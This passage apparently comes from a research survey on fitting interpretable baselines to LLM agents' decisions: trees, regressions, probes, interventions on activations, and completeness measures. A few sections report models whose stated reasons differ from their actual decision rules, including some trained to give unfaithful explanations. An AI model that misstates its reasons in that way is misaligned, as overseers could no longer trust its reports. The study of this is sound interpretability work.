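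Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves (endpoints) and removed rarely used branches as long as the reward stayed high enough. On a version of LunarLander, the full tree earned 90 percent of the original network's reward. It earned 62 percent with 126 leaves and 78 percent with 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that the rise from 62 to 78 percent may be partly due to chance. The 32-leaf tree still scored just above the level at which the task counts as solved. The pruning is based only on reward, not on whether the tree still makes the same choices as the network, so the smaller tree may perform well while choosing differently.

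Neither of these studies tested readability on people, but Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to use a tree to work out the action in four Ms. Pac-Man states. This tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether it helps them predict what the original network will do. The tree's questions are also about unnamed quantities that a neural network calculates, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so a person can follow them without learning anything about the game. The published trees show only the first three levels, while the reported rewards come from the full trees.

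### Putting the tree's path into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations based on a tree help people predict an agent's actions. (The lead author is a different Zhang from those of the bandit study and *SOCIOVERSE2*.) They used DAgger to train a tree on the agent's behaviour. To explain an action, they had an LLM put into words the path through the tree that led to it.

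The main task was a simulated search and rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew their real goals. Some agents explored every room before helping anyone, while others cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them. In some states, both kinds of agent would take the same action. For agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 percent of these ambiguous states when given the tree's path, and in none when given samples of the agent's behaviour instead. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume the agent was trying to rescue people as soon as possible.

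In the user study, 29 people predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the LLM's account of the path as with no explanation. If people were right half the time without an explanation, for example, this would raise their accuracy to 80 percent. Explanations by a human expert did not differ significantly from the LLM's.

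When a fixed template turned the path into text, the odds of a correct prediction were one eighteenth of those with the LLM's version. The two ratios together suggest that people predicted worse after reading the plain path than with no explanation. A tree that researchers consider readable may therefore still confuse other people.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They showed no significant preference for the LLM's account of the path over explanations based on samples of behaviour, although they made far worse predictions with the samples. They also could not reliably spot false statements. Researchers who only ask people how much they like or trust an explanation could miss both problems.

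This was an easy test for a tree because the policies were hand-written. A rule such as "explore all rooms, then clear rubble" consists of a few yes-or-no questions, but an LLM agent's policy may not.

### What changes for an LLM agent

LunarLander describes its state with eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and tilt. An LLM agent receives text, which a researcher has to turn into features before fitting an ordinary tree. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) avoids fixed features by building trees from plain-language questions that an LLM answers. One question could be whether a customer has already agreed to a refund. But the explanation depends on how another LLM interprets the text, as with the labels for state machines.

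The features also have to cover the agent's history. An agent looking for a tomato may need to know which shelves it has already searched, and the latest observation does not include this. *RLiD* (2026) trained small LLMs to imitate another language agent in ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks. The imitators solved every game when the prompt included the summary of earlier observations that the original agent used, but only about 90 percent of unfamiliar games when it included just the last two steps. A tree without the right features for the past would have the same problem.

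DAgger also requires the tree to act in the environment. In ALFWorld, the tree can choose from the simulator's list of permitted commands. Acting is much harder for a tree that imitates a coding agent, because a label such as "edit" does not specify what to write. The tree could predict the labels in the agent's log, but it could not repair the software or produce the new states that DAgger needs.

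Asking the agent for its choice in those new states is also difficult, because the LLM has to receive a history of the tree's actions as if they were its own. If the agent normally writes down its reasoning, the tree's history will lack that text. The researcher must either leave the reasoning out or get it from another source, and either option could change the LLM's next choice.

These queries cost money, too. The multi-agent trees with 1,800 questions each needed 100,000 recorded decisions. If every query to an LLM agent contained 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) of history, 100,000 decisions would require half a billion tokens, not counting repeated queries to measure how much the agent's own decisions vary. Dispoto and colleagues' method uses only a fixed set of recorded runs, but it needs an estimate of the value of every possible action, which LLM agents do not normally provide.

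Researchers have already used DAgger to train LLM agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses it to train smaller LLMs to repair software, and *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has a stronger model take over runs that a weaker one started. These studies show that a model can usefully continue another agent's history, but the student in both is an LLM, so it is no easier to interpret than its teacher.

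Two other studies come closer to a readable surrogate. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from LLMs fine-tuned to classify text. On tasks such as detecting toxic comments, rules with 16 variables matched the LLM's answer at least 90 percent of the time. But each classification is a single decision, and the method needs access to the LLM's internal activity. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) covers sequences of decisions and queries an LLM for its action in every state it can reach. A tree fitted to those actions would not need DAgger, because the data would already include every state the LLM could reach. This only works in small simulated tasks where the LLM sees the current state but not the history.

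A bandit task would be an easy way to test DAgger. In Wang and colleagues' planet experiment, the tree would only have to choose X or Y, and its features could include each planet's record, the last result and the number of rounds since the last switch. Because DeepSeek rarely switched planets, its own runs contain little evidence of what it would do after several switches. A tree that switched more often would produce histories with several switches, and DeepSeek could then choose X or Y for each one.

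### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using surrogates to explain decisions with serious consequences. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and a user who cannot tell which cases these are cannot trust any of its explanations. Rudin recommends starting with a model that people can understand.

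A surrogate can match the original's predictions while using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a system that uses only those two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly found that when open LLMs were used to explain closed ones, two models could agree in their predictions without relying on the same parts of the input.

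Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when a simple model performs well enough. A rule based only on age and the number of past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Simple models may also be enough for some tasks now given to LLMs. *Program Distillation* (2026) turned LLM-guided decisions on 27 control tasks into programs that run without an LLM, and on average these programs scored higher than policies trained with PPO. But nobody has a readable tree that can repair software or handle arbitrary customer requests, so many LLM agents can only be explained imperfectly or not at all.

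*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientific models also simplify, but are still useful if people know where they go wrong. This answers part of the objection, because anyone with a log of the agent's actions can see which ones the tree gets wrong and ignore its explanations for those actions. The reply does not address the COMPAS problem, where the surrogate gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

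An auditor, who usually cannot replace the original system, can deal with that problem by using the surrogate only to decide what to test. If the surrogate depends on race, the auditor can change a person's race in the input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the original system's answer changes. The surrogate does not need to be a perfect copy, because the conclusion rests on the test of the original system.

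Copies of a model made for auditing, called surrogates, can be very accurate, but the more accurate ones may be harder to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an LLM wrote surrogates for 32 medical models using only the models' answers. Of these models, 24 had planted flaws. The LLM's surrogates explained 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' predictions and typically had 128 terms, while a human analyst's explained 95.9 percent with 42 terms. A surrogate supplied by the system's owner may also mislead an auditor. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) discusses surrogates designed to look fairer than the original. An auditor can expose such a surrogate by finding a case where it and the original give different answers.

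Another reply is to explain one decision at a time, without a surrogate. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches the states around a decision for all the connected ones in which the agent would take the same action, and for the smallest changes that would alter that action. For example, it might find that a robot would turn left anywhere in the corridor unless the door ahead were open. Because the search queries the agent itself, there is no imitation error. Fitting a simple model to the area around one decision can still introduce this error. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), local linear models quickly became inaccurate as the original network grew more complex, and ordinary decision trees lost accuracy at moderate complexity. Only trees with gradual instead of yes-or-no splits stayed accurate.

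An exact search needs states made of a manageable number of separate parts, such as a position and whether a door is open. An LLM agent's history can vary in too many ways to check them all. A researcher can still edit one detail of the history and ask the agent again, as in the six-round example, but details the researcher did not think to change may also affect the decision.

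## Testing a recovered rule against stated reasons, planted rules and internal representations

A baseline that predicts a model's choices may still be wrong about why the model makes them. One check is to ask the model for its reasons and compare them with the baseline's explanation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) did this with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each at two settings for how much the model reasoned before answering.

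### Stated and inferred reasons

The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high, and each was better than the other on at least one attribute. Along with its choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems. It gives the probability of choosing option A as

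P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f)))

Here d_f is A's level minus B's level on attribute f, with low counted as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The weight β_f sets how much the attribute matters, and β₀ allows for a general preference for the option labelled A. Each attribute contributes β_f × d_f to the total. The table shows the calculation for one choice between two drugs, using invented weights.

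| Attribute | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | high | medium | 1 | 1.5 |
| Safety | 1.0 | low | high | −2 | −2.0 |
| Durability | 0.6 | high | low | 2 | 1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | medium | medium | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.7. If β₀ is 0, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) = 0.67, so the regression predicts A. Its main attribute is the one that contributes most towards the predicted option, which here is efficacy. Safety's contribution is larger in absolute value, but it counts against A.

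On 100 new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices. An appendix reports that two simpler rules predicted fewer, 69.2 percent for adding up the differences with equal weights and 63.4 percent for counting the attributes on which each option was better. The noise ceiling for any rule that gives one answer per problem was about 84 percent, because two answers to the same problem agreed only 73.3 percent of the time on average across repeated samples and reordered prompts.

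The regression's main attribute matched the one the model named in only 61.0 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 85.2 percent for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on the policy problems to 36.8 percent for GPT-5-nano with less reasoning on the software problems. Yet the regression predicted 86.5 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices in that setting.

The average of 61.0 percent is hard to interpret by itself. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its main attribute favours that option, so it can't match a reason that favours the option the model chose. This could account for about half of the mismatches. But many matches are easy to get, because the chosen option is often better on only one attribute. If all attribute levels were equally likely, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match the regression about half the time.

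### Which account is wrong?

A mismatch between the model's stated reason and the regression's main attribute does not show that the model misreported its reasons, because the main attribute is also inferred and could be wrong. Suppose a model rejects any drug with low safety and otherwise chooses the more effective one. The regression gives safety the same weight in every problem, so efficacy may come out as the main attribute even where the model rejected a drug for low safety. If the model cited safety in that case, its account would be correct.

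The inferred reason also depends on the form of the fitted model. Freedman and Toni tried a lookup table that can treat combinations of attributes differently. It predicted 80.6 percent of choices, almost the same as the regression, but picked a different main attribute in 7 percent of cases. Near-ties between attributes also cause many of the disagreements with the LLM's own reasons. In the example, efficacy leads durability by only 0.3. The LLM named a different attribute in 42.0 percent of the quarter of real cases with the narrowest leads, compared with 11.0 percent of the quarter with the widest. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the main attribute as the one that most favoured the option the LLM had chosen.

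They also tested the two accounts by changing the problems. In 314 cases where the accounts disagreed, they removed one attribute and asked the model to choose again. Removing the regression's main attribute changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0 percent. Setting the attribute to medium for both options instead gave similar results, 59.6 and 30.6 percent. This is good evidence that the regression more often identified the attribute with the larger effect. Some choices would have changed anyway, though, so it would be useful to repeat the unaltered problems as a control.

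The test also doesn't always show which attribute mattered most. In the example, setting efficacy to medium for both drugs lowers the total from 0.7 to −0.8, and doing the same with durability lowers it to −0.5. Either change switches the prediction to B.

All of these are single choices, so the study is only a starting point for testing an agent. Suppose an agent treats one patient over ten visits, choosing a drug each time and seeing the result. The regression would need features for the patient's earlier responses. It would also have to account for choices made to gain information, since the agent may try a new drug to see how the patient responds rather than for any of the drug's listed attributes. Asking the agent for its reasons could change its later choices, because each answer would become part of its history. The researcher could avoid this by asking in a separate copy of the run.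 To test how an early observation affects the agent's choices, the researcher would have to change it and let the run continue, because the effect might appear only several visits later.

### Models with planted preferences

Researchers can test both a recovered rule and a model's stated reasons by training the model to follow a rule they already know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes. The models saw 50 example choices per character but never the weights.

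A logistic regression fitted to the trained models' new choices recovered the planted weights well, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The weights the models reported correlated less well with the regression's weights, at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' guesses had correlations close to 0, so common sense can't explain the trained models' partial success. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not used in those examples.

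A model can also learn a preference well before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B. Early in training, the weights behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. If the early model's stated reasons had disagreed with a regression on its choices, the regression would usually have been closer to the truth.

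Even an accurate report may not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training on choices could also have given Plunkett and colleagues' models a stored description of their preferences, which they later retrieved. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for signs that choices and reports depend on the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one, and measured which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones.

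This supports a shared cause, but all the accurate reporters started from the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions could have produced the gap. Comparing accurate and inaccurate reporters built from the same version would rule this out.

### Recovering planted decision trees

The regressions in these experiments had an advantage because the planted rules were also weighted sums. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision trees instead and tested recovery with much less data. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or violating a safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, and each copy learned a different tree that used one to four of them.

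Zhong and colleagues also controlled what the models said about their decisions. They trained a third of the models to give the true reasons and another third to give reasons based on fields that had no role in the tree. The rest received no training in explanation.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions and tried to write down the rule behind them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. In some conditions, GPT-5.1 also received the model's explanations or the output of an interpretability tool. The most useful tool was relevance patching, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. The table shows the share of decisions on the other inputs that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

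| Method | No trained explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ten examples | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.1, examples and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.1, examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Tree search, ten examples | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Copy the decision for the most similar example | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.0% |

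Faithful explanations raised GPT-5.1's score by almost nine points over the examples alone. Unfaithful ones lowered it by about two points, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5.1 could presumably discard some false explanations because they contradicted the ten decisions it had seen.

The tree search, the transparent baseline, samples many decision trees, keeps those that agree with all ten examples, and predicts by majority vote. It scored 2 to 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.1 with the same examples, and in the unfaithful condition it matched relevance patching without looking inside the model. But the search relied on knowing that the rule was a tree, and nobody knows which family of rules to search for an ordinary LLM agent.

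Ten examples are also too few for the larger trees. GPT-5.1's accuracy from examples alone was 94.4 percent for trees that used one field, 83.9 percent for two, 64.5 percent for three and 57.2 percent for four. A tree with four fields has 16 endpoints, so at least six have no example. Choosing examples that distinguish between the remaining candidate trees would probably work better than choosing them at random, as with choosing opponents in the prisoner's dilemma.

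Prediction scores understated how much relevance patching helped to find the right reasons. In the condition without trained explanations, patching raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points, but it raised the overlap between the fields in the guessed and true rules from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. GPT-5.1 often found the right fields without finding the exact thresholds, such as a risk score above 70.

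Even in this experiment, the known rule only links inputs to decisions. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the network stores the rule as a tree or checks the fields in the tree's order. The experiment also tests single decisions, so the results don't show how well the same methods would recover a rule that depends on a long history.

### Finding a baseline's quantities inside a model

Some baselines contain quantities that the agent might also calculate, such as the expected value of each option. Researchers can look for these quantities in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They usually fit a simple formula, called a probe, that estimates a quantity from the activations. If the estimates are accurate for new inputs, the researchers have decoded the quantity.

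Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose an agent in the planet task always repeats its last choice. The prompt lists every earlier result, so the activations may well include a record of how often planet X has given a reward. A probe could then estimate the Rescorla-Wagner value of X, even though this value has no effect on the agent's choices. A stronger test is to change the decoded quantity inside the network and see whether the choice changes.

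In an early study that used both methods, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a two-step game. The model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again to receive a reward. The first choice never earned a reward directly, so a good player had to learn which place led to better rewards.

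Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's choices with Q-learning, which extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule to future rewards. Q-learning's surprise signal, the temporal-difference error, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value the player had expected. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than a version that used only immediate rewards.

A third model, which only repeated frequent past choices, fitted worse than chance. A habit model whose strength can fall to zero should never do so on the data used to fit it. This suggests that this model's strength could not be adjusted properly, so its poor fit is weak evidence against habit. Demircan and colleagues propose adding a preference for repetition to Q-learning.

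They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the surprise signal. When they switched it off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with the signal did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning.

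This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but it has two weaknesses. The control feature may have been mostly inactive, in which case switching it off would do little whatever its role. And almost any damage that makes an agent play more randomly will make it look less like Q-learning. A more specific test would increase the tested feature's activation after one outcome and check whether Llama becomes more likely to repeat the choice that led to it, by about as much as the learning rule predicts.

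### Value information that does not determine the action

More recent work has found agents that choose badly even though their activations contain information about the better choice. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks. In one, the agent crossed a five-by-five grid with obstacles that it could see only from an adjacent square. In the other, WebShop, it searched a simulated online shop for a product that matched a request.

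Luo and colleagues trained probes to identify the better action from the activations. On the grid, the better move was the one that left the shorter route to the goal, given the obstacles seen so far. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent finish the task 40 times after that click.

The table shows how often the probe was right when the agent was wrong. The last two columns show the agents' results before and after an intervention, measured as the share of grids solved or the average WebShop reward (maximum 1).

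| Task and model | Agent wrong, probe right | Original result | Result after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The reverse case, in which the agent was right and the probe wrong, occurred in less than 2 percent of grid decisions and 8 to 13 percent of WebShop decisions. This imbalance is partly expected, because the probes were trained on correct answers and the agents were not. On the grid, the probe may also have computed the better move from the map, which the activations contain in detail. The probe beat a rule that picks the move with the shortest straight-line route, ignoring obstacles, but that rule was not trained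 on examples, so this comparison does not rule that out. Training the same kind of probe on the map itself would show how much the agent's processing adds.

The interventions give clearer evidence about what affects the choice. Luo and colleagues first shifted the activations in the direction that raises the probe's estimate of one action's value. When the shift was just large enough to produce the intended change in that estimate, it had little effect on the agent's preference. Larger shifts worked in some layers of the network, but not consistently.

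*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a similar result for an LLM choosing between options linked to pain and pleasure. Shifting the model's activations along a direction that separates pain from pleasure changed its choices only modestly, and mostly when the shift was large.

Luo and colleagues then recorded how activations change when an action's value changes, for example when a free square on the map becomes an obstacle. Reproducing those activation changes shifted the agents' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. Equally large changes in random directions did not shift preferences consistently. For the results in the last column of the table, a probe picked the better action at each step, and the intervention pushed the agent towards it.

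The improvement shows that these changes can affect actions, but it doesn't show that they represent only value. A new obstacle alters both the value of a move and the agent's information about which squares it can enter, so the intervention may have copied some of each. Luo and colleagues also replaced moves off the grid or into known obstacles with valid ones. If they did this only in the runs with the intervention, it could explain part of the gain. GPT-OSS-20B solved only six more of the 100 test grids with the intervention.

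Given this result, a researcher with a fitted baseline has reason to be careful about which quantities to decode. A probe could find excellent action values in Qwen2.5-7B, even though the model solved only 14 percent of the grids and went back and forth between squares in most runs. A baseline that always picks the action with the highest decoded value would predict this agent badly.

A model's own account may also omit information that is present in its activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether eight open models could report that researchers had altered their activations. The models' reports were no better than guessing, while probes detected the alteration with 95.8 and 75.0 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. A model's failure to mention a quantity is therefore weak evidence that the quantity is absent from its activations.

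### Beliefs about an opponent

In a repeated game, a baseline may assume that the agent first works out what kind of opponent it faces and then picks the best reply. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* looked for a belief about the opponent's type in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The agent played the prisoner's dilemma 50 times against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, grim trigger and a random player.

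The researchers stopped the agent's written reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about the next move. They recorded the probability of each answer. The agent's answer about the opponent tended to change before its planned move did, as the baseline would predict. When the opponent always cooperated, the agent identified this strategy in 2 percent of rounds before reasoning and 88 percent afterwards, and it usually defected after identifying it.

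Against tit for tat, reasoning made the agent's play worse. The agent identified the opponent about half the time both before and after reasoning, but its probability of cooperating, the best reply, fell from 71 to 35 percent. In 95 percent of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. A baseline that forms one belief from the history and keeps it would miss these reversals.

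Asking about the opponent may affect the result, because a multiple-choice question makes the agent pick a strategy even if it would not otherwise have considered one. The researchers also removed individual sentences from the reasoning and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. This shows that some of the written reasoning influences what follows, but a sentence about the opponent also contains other information, such as a summary of past moves.

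They also looked for ideas the agent had not written down, using a method that estimates from the activations which words the model is inclined to produce. In 74 percent of rounds, words related to being exploited appeared among the top 20 candidates at least once, although the agent never wrote any of them. But each round offered many chances for such a word to appear, so a comparison with unrelated words would help show whether 74 percent is high.

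The study leaves interventions on these ideas to future work. One intervention would take a round in which the agent mistakes a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects, and replace the activations linked to that belief with those from a round in which it identified tit for tat correctly. If the belief guides the choice, the agent should become more likely to cooperate. Replacing activations unrelated to the opponent should have much less effect.

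## What the cases share and how to judge a match

The studies in the earlier sections scored their baselines in very different ways. The table compares one study from each of the seven cases: Krishnamurthy and colleagues on bandit tasks, Anwar and Georgalos's estimates for GPT-5.2 in the prisoner's dilemma, Wang and colleagues on rock-paper-scissors, Bhandary and colleagues on the resource game, Cho and colleagues on tool-using agents, Qian and colleagues on decision trees, and Freedman and Toni on stated reasons.

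| Case | What the study matched | Baseline | Rivals | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit tasks | Whole runs and single choices | Fixed algorithms | Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, against one another | Why GPT-4 stayed with buttons that had a worse record |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Single choices | Fixed strategies with fitted shares and error rate | Six strategies, against one another | Whether GPT-5.2 follows tit for tat or grim trigger when people rarely defect |
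| Rock-paper-scissors | Single choices | Fitted programs | Nash equilibrium, a learning model, a neural network | Whether larger opponent models are why the strongest LLMs win |
| Resource game | Group totals | Random rule sets, keeping the closest 1 percent | The other random rule sets | The effects of announcements, permission to lie and the truthfulness record |
| Tool-using agents | Single steps and the transitions in whole runs | Fitted state machines | RPNI, stored workflows, a neural network | What in the agent's situation leads to a step |
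| Decision trees | Single choices and reward from whole runs | Fitted trees | Logistic and linear regression | Why a tree can agree with a network more often than a regression does and still earn less |
| Stated reasons | Single choices and named attributes | Fitted regressions | Equal weights, counting attributes, a lookup table | Why the models named a different attribute in 39 percent of cases |

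Most of the fitted baselines had the easier test, because they received the agent's real history at every step. The bandit algorithms and the trees also ran on their own, and for both, the ranking depended on whether the researchers looked at single choices or whole runs.

The raw scores are not comparable either. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash had a likelihood of 0.49 per choice with three possible moves. The state machines averaged 0.52 per step, with many more possible activities. The regressions predicted 80.4 percent of choices between two options. Comparing these numbers requires knowing how well guessing would do and how well the best possible predictor would do. Economists have developed measures for this to judge theories of human choice, and the same measures work for LLM agents.

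### Completeness

An accuracy of 55 percent would be impressive for predicting whether a share price will rise, but dreadful for predicting the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to argue that a model's error means little by itself. They compare it with the error of a naive rule, such as guessing, and with the lowest error that any rule could reach from the same information. Completeness is the reduction in error that the model achieves, divided by the largest reduction possible:

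completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best possible error)

Suppose an agent chooses between two options. Guessing is wrong 50 percent of the time, the baseline is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the best possible predictor is wrong 10 percent of the time. The baseline removes 30 of the 40 percentage points of error that any predictor could remove, so its completeness is 30/40 = 0.75.

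Low completeness means a better rule could predict more from the same inputs. If completeness is close to 1, a new rule will hardly help, and the researcher has to find new inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues found both situations in research on people. A leading model of how people value gambles was 95 percent complete, although its errors were still large. Their best model of how people try to imitate random coin flips was only 24 percent complete.

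Cho and colleagues' state machines replayed new runs almost perfectly, but they look less impressive on this scale. For predicting the next activity, the naive rule can be to always name the most common one, and the small neural network can serve as the best available predictor. The machines' completeness is then 0.47 for SWE-agent, 0.60 for the telecom tasks, 0.78 for the airline and 0.85 for the shop. These figures are upper limits, because a predictor better than the network would increase the largest possible reduction in error and so lower the machines' completeness.

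Completeness can also be calculated for group totals. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that rule-based agents can interpret the LLM agents' behaviour "at least partially", and completeness could measure to what extent. The naive error would be the error of an average random population, and the best possible error would come from predicting each LLM run from the other LLM runs with the same prompt. If these errors were 80 and 15 percent, and the closest rule-based populations had an error of 35 percent, their completeness would be (80 − 35)/(80 − 15) = 0.69. If every rule set fitted badly, completeness would be low, but some populations would still rank in the closest 1 percent.

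### Estimating the noise ceiling

The best possible error is the hardest part of the formula to find. With an LLM agent, a researcher can estimate it by restoring the same history and asking for the next choice many times. This is almost impossible with a person, who remembers the first time. If the agent picks A in 90 percent of the repetitions and B otherwise, the best single prediction is A, which is wrong 10 percent of the time, so the noise ceiling on accuracy is 90 percent. On the likelihood scale, a perfect model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and reaches 0.9^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 = 0.72 per choice.

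A few repetitions can make an agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent flips a coin and the researcher asks three times, the more common answer makes up 75 percent of the three on average. That suggests a ceiling of 75 percent when the real one is 50. The share of pairs of answers that agree doesn't have this bias. For an agent that picks A with probability p, it is

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

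With p at 0.9, two answers agree 82 percent of the time.

Agreement averaged over many histories gives only a range for the ceiling. The ceiling of about 84 percent in Freedman and Toni's experiment assumes that the models were equally unsure about every problem. If they were certain about some problems and chose at random on the rest, the same rate of agreement would mean a ceiling of only 73.3 percent. Since the regressions predicted 80.4 percent of choices, the true ceiling is probably nearer the top of the range, although the regressions could use a preference for the option labelled A, which this agreement rate counts as noise. With a ceiling of 84 percent, the regressions' completeness is 0.89. Repeating each problem enough times would show which problems the models were unsure about and remove most of the uncertainty about the ceiling.

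Table lookup is an alternative that needs no new queries. The researcher makes a table of the most common recorded choice for each combination of inputs and uses it to predict new choices. This works only with many observations per combination. In the rock-paper-scissors data, each LLM made 90,000 choices. A table based on the last two rounds has 81 possible histories, with about 1,100 choices for each if they are equally common. With four rounds there are 6,561 histories and about 14 choices for each, and with six rounds there are more histories than choices.

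Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a flexible learning algorithm can replace the table when the table becomes too sparse. But such an algorithm may predict poorly. For example, if the neural network from the rock-paper-scissors study were used as the ceiling, three of the discovered programs would have a completeness above 1.

### What counts as input

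The best possible error depends on the predictor's inputs. Suppose that 80 percent of tests fail for the earlier coding agent, which edits after a failed test and submits after a passed one. A state machine that records only that a test ran predicts an edit and is wrong 20 percent of the time. No rule with the same input can do better, so the machine's completeness is 1. If the test result also counts as input, the best possible error is 0. With a naive error of 50 percent, the same machine's completeness is then (50 − 20)/50 = 0.6.

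Asking the agent again from the same history accounts for everything it saw, while table lookup uses only the inputs the researcher chose, so it helps to calculate both error rates. If the table is wrong 20 percent of the time and the repeated answers put the best possible error at 10 percent, half of the table's error comes from missing inputs or sparse data. A more complex rule with the same inputs will not remove the part that comes from missing inputs.

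The repetitions also have to keep details such as the order of the options constant. Otherwise, any effect of the order counts as noise and lowers the ceiling. A very low temperature raises the ceiling toward 100 percent, because the agent gives nearly the same answer every time. A baseline may therefore look less complete at a low temperature than at a high one, although the rule behind the agent's choices is the same.

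Completeness also depends on the situations in the data. In a prisoner's dilemma where the other player almost never defects, the always-cooperate strategy can be nearly complete even for an agent that would punish every defection. Researchers should report which opponents or tasks a completeness figure covers.

### Restrictiveness

A model can be highly complete because it captures how the agent chooses, or because it could have fitted almost any choices. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) distinguish the two in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* by fitting the model to many randomly generated patterns of behaviour. For each pattern, they divide the model's remaining error by that of a naive rule. Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. It is 0 for a model that fits every pattern perfectly and 1 for a model that never improves on the naive rule.

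For example, suppose an agent's choice between A and B can depend only on its last choice and whether that choice won. That gives four situations, so there are 16 possible rules for choosing A or B in each situation. The table shows how well three models fit these rules on average, if all four situations are equally common.

| Model | Average error after fitting | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Always A or always B | 31% | 0.625 |
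| The same two rules, plus keep-or-change and its opposite | 25% | 0.5 |
| A table with a separate entry for each situation | 0% | 0 |

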